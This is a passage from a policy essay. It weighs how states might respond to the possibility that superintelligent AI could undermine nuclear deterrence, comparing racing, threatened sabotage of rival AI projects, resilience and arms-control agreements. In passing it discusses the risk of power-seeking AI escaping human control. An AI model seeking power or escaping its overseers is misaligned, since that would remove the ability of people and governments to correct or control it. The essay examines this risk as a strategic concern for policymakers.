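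Many people who write about superweapons have something to gain from what readers conclude. Aschenbrenner founded an investment firm focused on AGI. Alexandr Wang, who co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, ran Scale AI when the paper came out, and the company sold its services to the Pentagon. The RAND researcher Karl Mueller warns in the Perry World House volume that companies and individuals have "potent incentives" to exaggerate what AGI could do, because exaggeration attracts investment. The RAND programme behind that volume takes money from philanthropists, several of whom also fund work on the dangers of AI, though RAND says donors have no influence on its findings. These interests give readers a reason to check whether an author has left out inconvenient evidence, though they don't make the author's argument wrong.

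### Why the probability doesn't settle the policy

The right policy also depends on how bad each mistake would be and whether acting makes the danger worse. Suppose losing the nuclear deterrent would do harm equal to 1,000 times the cost of a programme to protect it, and the programme would prevent half of that harm. The programme is then worth its cost if the claim has more than a 0.2 per cent chance of being true.

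Racing has to meet a much higher standard. Suppose the claim has a 10 per cent chance of being true, and racing raises a country's chance of building superintelligence first from 50 to 80 per cent. Racing then lowers the risk of defeat by a rival by 3 percentage points. If it adds more than 3 points to the risk of an equally bad disaster, such as nuclear war, it does more harm than good. If the claim has a 50 per cent chance of being true, the limit is 15 points.

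Even a false belief in superweapons could cause such a disaster. If major powers come to think that AI may weaken their deterrents, Pimpale expects them to build more nuclear weapons, allow less time for decisions and rely more on launching on warning. He also expects them to compete over satellites and target each other's AI and chip industries. They would have reason to start before anyone had built a superweapon.

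Mueller thinks an AI race would be most likely to cause a war through a preventive attack, in which a state strikes to stop a rival's progress. A state may attack even when its prospects are poor if it expects waiting to be worse. Mueller's example is Japan in 1941, and he finds it plausible that Chinese leaders facing a decisive defeat in the race to AGI would feel the same way. But he adds that deterrence usually works and that leaders rarely take large risks knowingly. Fearon also considers a planned first strike unlikely. He worries more about a crisis in which each side fears the other is about to strike.

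Another reason for doubt, according to Rendall and colleagues, is that policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. It is also hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear power over what looks like harmless research. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and Rendall and colleagues think a state might take a similar risk if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

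Dismissing the claim is also risky. Pimpale argues that a country that has fallen behind in AI can close the gap only if it acts early, because once the lead is large enough, the leader will already have trained the AI it needs. A government that waited for proof would have only quick measures left, such as dispersing its launchers, and those might not be enough.

### Four responses

The four main proposals depend on the claim to very different degrees.

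| Response | If the claim is true | If the claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| Racing to lead | The winner may gain dominance, if it can control its AI | The race adds danger and produces no decisive weapon |
| Threatening sabotage | The threat may prevent a bid for dominance, if rivals believe it | States risk war over an advantage that doesn't exist |
| AGI Rideout | Resilience limits the damage but may not save the deterrent | It still protects against sabotage and cyberattack |
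| Restraint by agreement | Nobody builds the weapon, if states can check compliance | It still reduces the risk that AI escapes control |

**Racing to lead.** Aschenbrenner wants the United States to stay well ahead, partly so that it can use some of its lead to make AI safe. It would then set up an international safety regime from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues object that he assumes China won't attack before the United States reaches that position. They say he also assumes that Washington could then intimidate Beijing, or disarm and overthrow its government without unacceptable losses. They add that an American monopoly could help a dictator take power in the United States.

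A short lead would make racing even less rewarding. New weapons have spread quickly to other countries able to build them, and an article in Lawfare argues that AI will spread faster still. The essayist Gwern asks what a country would do with a one-year lead, and whether anyone who wants to win the race has a plan for that year. Supporters of racing could answer that very fast AI might do a great deal in a year. They would still need to say what it would do, because a country that reached superintelligence first and only grew richer would still be in danger from its rival.

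The political scientist Sarah Kreps argues for speed without assuming a superweapon. In the Perry World House volume, she argues that the most dangerous time is a long period before AGI, when nobody knows what rivals can do, so getting through it quickly and openly could be safer. In the same volume, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage argues that haste leads companies and governments to neglect safety and security. Kreps's argument supports openness more than racing, since countries that race have strong reasons to keep secrets.

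**Threatening sabotage.** Hendrycks and colleagues call their plan to deter bids for AI dominance "mutual assured AI malfunction". The threatened sabotage ranges from covertly degrading the training of a rival's models to damaging its data centres. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI is artificial superintelligence) breaks the argument into three steps. China expects to be almost powerless if the United States alone has superintelligence, so it sabotages American projects, and the United States backs down to avoid a world war. If each step had a 70 per cent chance given the ones before it, the threat would succeed about a third of the time. The first step depends only on what China expects, so the threat could work even if superweapons are impossible.

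RAND's reply, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), mainly objects that the threat isn't credible, and Mazarr restates this objection in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. Without nuclear weapons, neither country could hit the hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland. Neither could be sure how far its rival had got, and there is no obvious point at which to attack. Each side would grow more suspicious of the other, and Mazarr fears a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". He argues that peace during the Cold War depended on neither side being able to gain from striking first, whereas this plan relies on a standing threat to do so.

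AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) also concludes that watching a rival's progress is harder than the plan's supporters admit. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answered their critics in AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They point out that intelligence agencies already spy on rival AI projects and that military cyber units routinely prepare attacks on data centres. They also regard sabotage as self-defence, because they think a bid for dominance through superintelligence can count as an act of war.

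Some sabotage will probably happen whatever anyone's official policy is. But Mueller notes that attacks small enough to hide may have limited effects. The attacks most likely to stop a project are therefore the hardest to threaten credibly, while smaller, more believable attacks might only delay it.

**AGI Rideout.** In *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, Frelinger and Mueller propose that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter rivals' new weapons as they appear, rather than try to win the AI race or slow it. Mueller's earlier chapter suggests that a country could protect its AI industry by concealing and hardening important sites, actively defending them, and spreading the work around so that no single loss would be crippling.

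Most of these measures don't threaten anyone, so they shouldn't frighten a rival into attacking. But a government has to pay for them in advance, an attacker will look for whatever is left unprotected, and companies may refuse to become less efficient. Resilience also conflicts with the sabotage plan, which works only if each side's AI projects stay vulnerable. Protecting data centres doesn't help hide submarines, so if the claim is true, a country needs separate measures for its nuclear forces.

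Mazarr's plan also centres on resilience, but adds formal promises by the US and China not to attack each other's AI projects. He thinks the danger from superweapons that could disarm a rival is "not so great", because he expects superintelligence to come in many small steps and unevenly across fields. If he is wrong and progress is sudden, hardened networks would still help, but the promises would probably offer little protection.

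**Restraint by agreement.** Rendall and colleagues argue that the United States should avoid provoking a race and should work with China on AI safety. They fear that a race could be lost or could start a war, but their greatest concern is that no state would control the AI. They cite a survey in which 40 per cent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. A state that hurries has less time to work out how to keep control, and the least careful project could decide the outcome for everyone. Hendrycks and his co-authors share this worry, warning in a passage Rendall and colleagues quote that officials might accept a "double-digit risk" of losing control rather than fall behind a rival.

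How a government should read a low estimate of the chance that a state gains a superweapon depends on why the estimate is low. The chance may be low because submarines are hard to find, which is reassuring. It may also be low because no state could control an AI powerful enough to build such a weapon, which is much worse than the original threat.

An agreement to limit AI would be hard to verify. In the Perry World House volume, the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe point out that military and civilian AI look almost identical, so inspectors would have to see secrets that no government wants to reveal. They propose a "cartel" of leading states and companies that would set common standards, such as distinct hardware or digital watermarks for military systems. Rendall and colleagues add that better algorithms may eventually let people build superintelligence on ordinary computers,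 which would make any limit hard to enforce.

Pimpale doubts that the leading country would sign a treaty that benefits only its rival. His objection is strong if the treaty is only about superweapons. But losing control of AI would harm the leader too, so it would have a reason to sign a treaty that reduced this risk, provided its government believed the risk was real.

Sharing safety research requires much less trust. During the Cold War the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because it didn't want an accidental Soviet launch either. Rendall and colleagues think countries could share methods for controlling AI for the same reason, even without a treaty.

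### Steps that make sense at most estimates

Some measures are worth taking whether the probability is 1 per cent or 30. In *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, Mazarr and Agachi (2025) compare six possible strategies and then look for "no-regret steps" of this kind. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) argues for putting resilience and risk management at the centre of national AI strategy.

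A government's first priority should be protecting its ability to retaliate. Fearon recommends backup communications and secure control systems even against today's technology, and stronger nuclear command links would help against ordinary hackers as well as a superintelligence. More submarines at sea would also help. But a government should avoid relying more on launching on warning, because false alarms are possible whether or not AI ever produces a superweapon.

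Governments also need to know who has attacked them. Mueller calls the ability to trace covert cyberattacks "unequivocally desirable", because it discourages sabotage without threatening a state that isn't planning any. Better intelligence about rivals' AI would help a government update its estimate and could prevent it from attacking out of mistaken fear.

Research on verification keeps an agreement possible. The Institute for Progress (IFP) recommends building a data centre that outsiders could fully check, and funding research into how to verify what AI systems are doing. It also wants intelligence agencies to find ways to monitor other countries' AI computing without their cooperation. These steps are useful both to a government that wants a treaty and to one that expects its rival to cheat. IFP's proposal to extend the American lead with tighter chip controls is closer to racing, and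 the case for it depends more on how valuable a lead is.

Talking more carefully about AI has almost no downside. Mueller advises a country that is ahead not to oversell AGI's military potential when its rival is insecure, though he admits that the American government has less influence over perceptions than the companies do. He also suggests that the US and China hold talks on reducing the risks of AI.

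A government can keep the more drastic measures in reserve and decide in advance what evidence would justify them. Suppose a rival's successful trial of a submarine-detecting sensor raised the estimated chance of the sensor working in practice from 5 to 14 per cent. The government would have good reason to send more submarines to sea, and it could call them back if the sensor later failed. The same trial wouldn't justify an attack on the rival's data centres, because there would still be about a six in seven chance that the government was risking nuclear war to stop a sensor that was never going to work.
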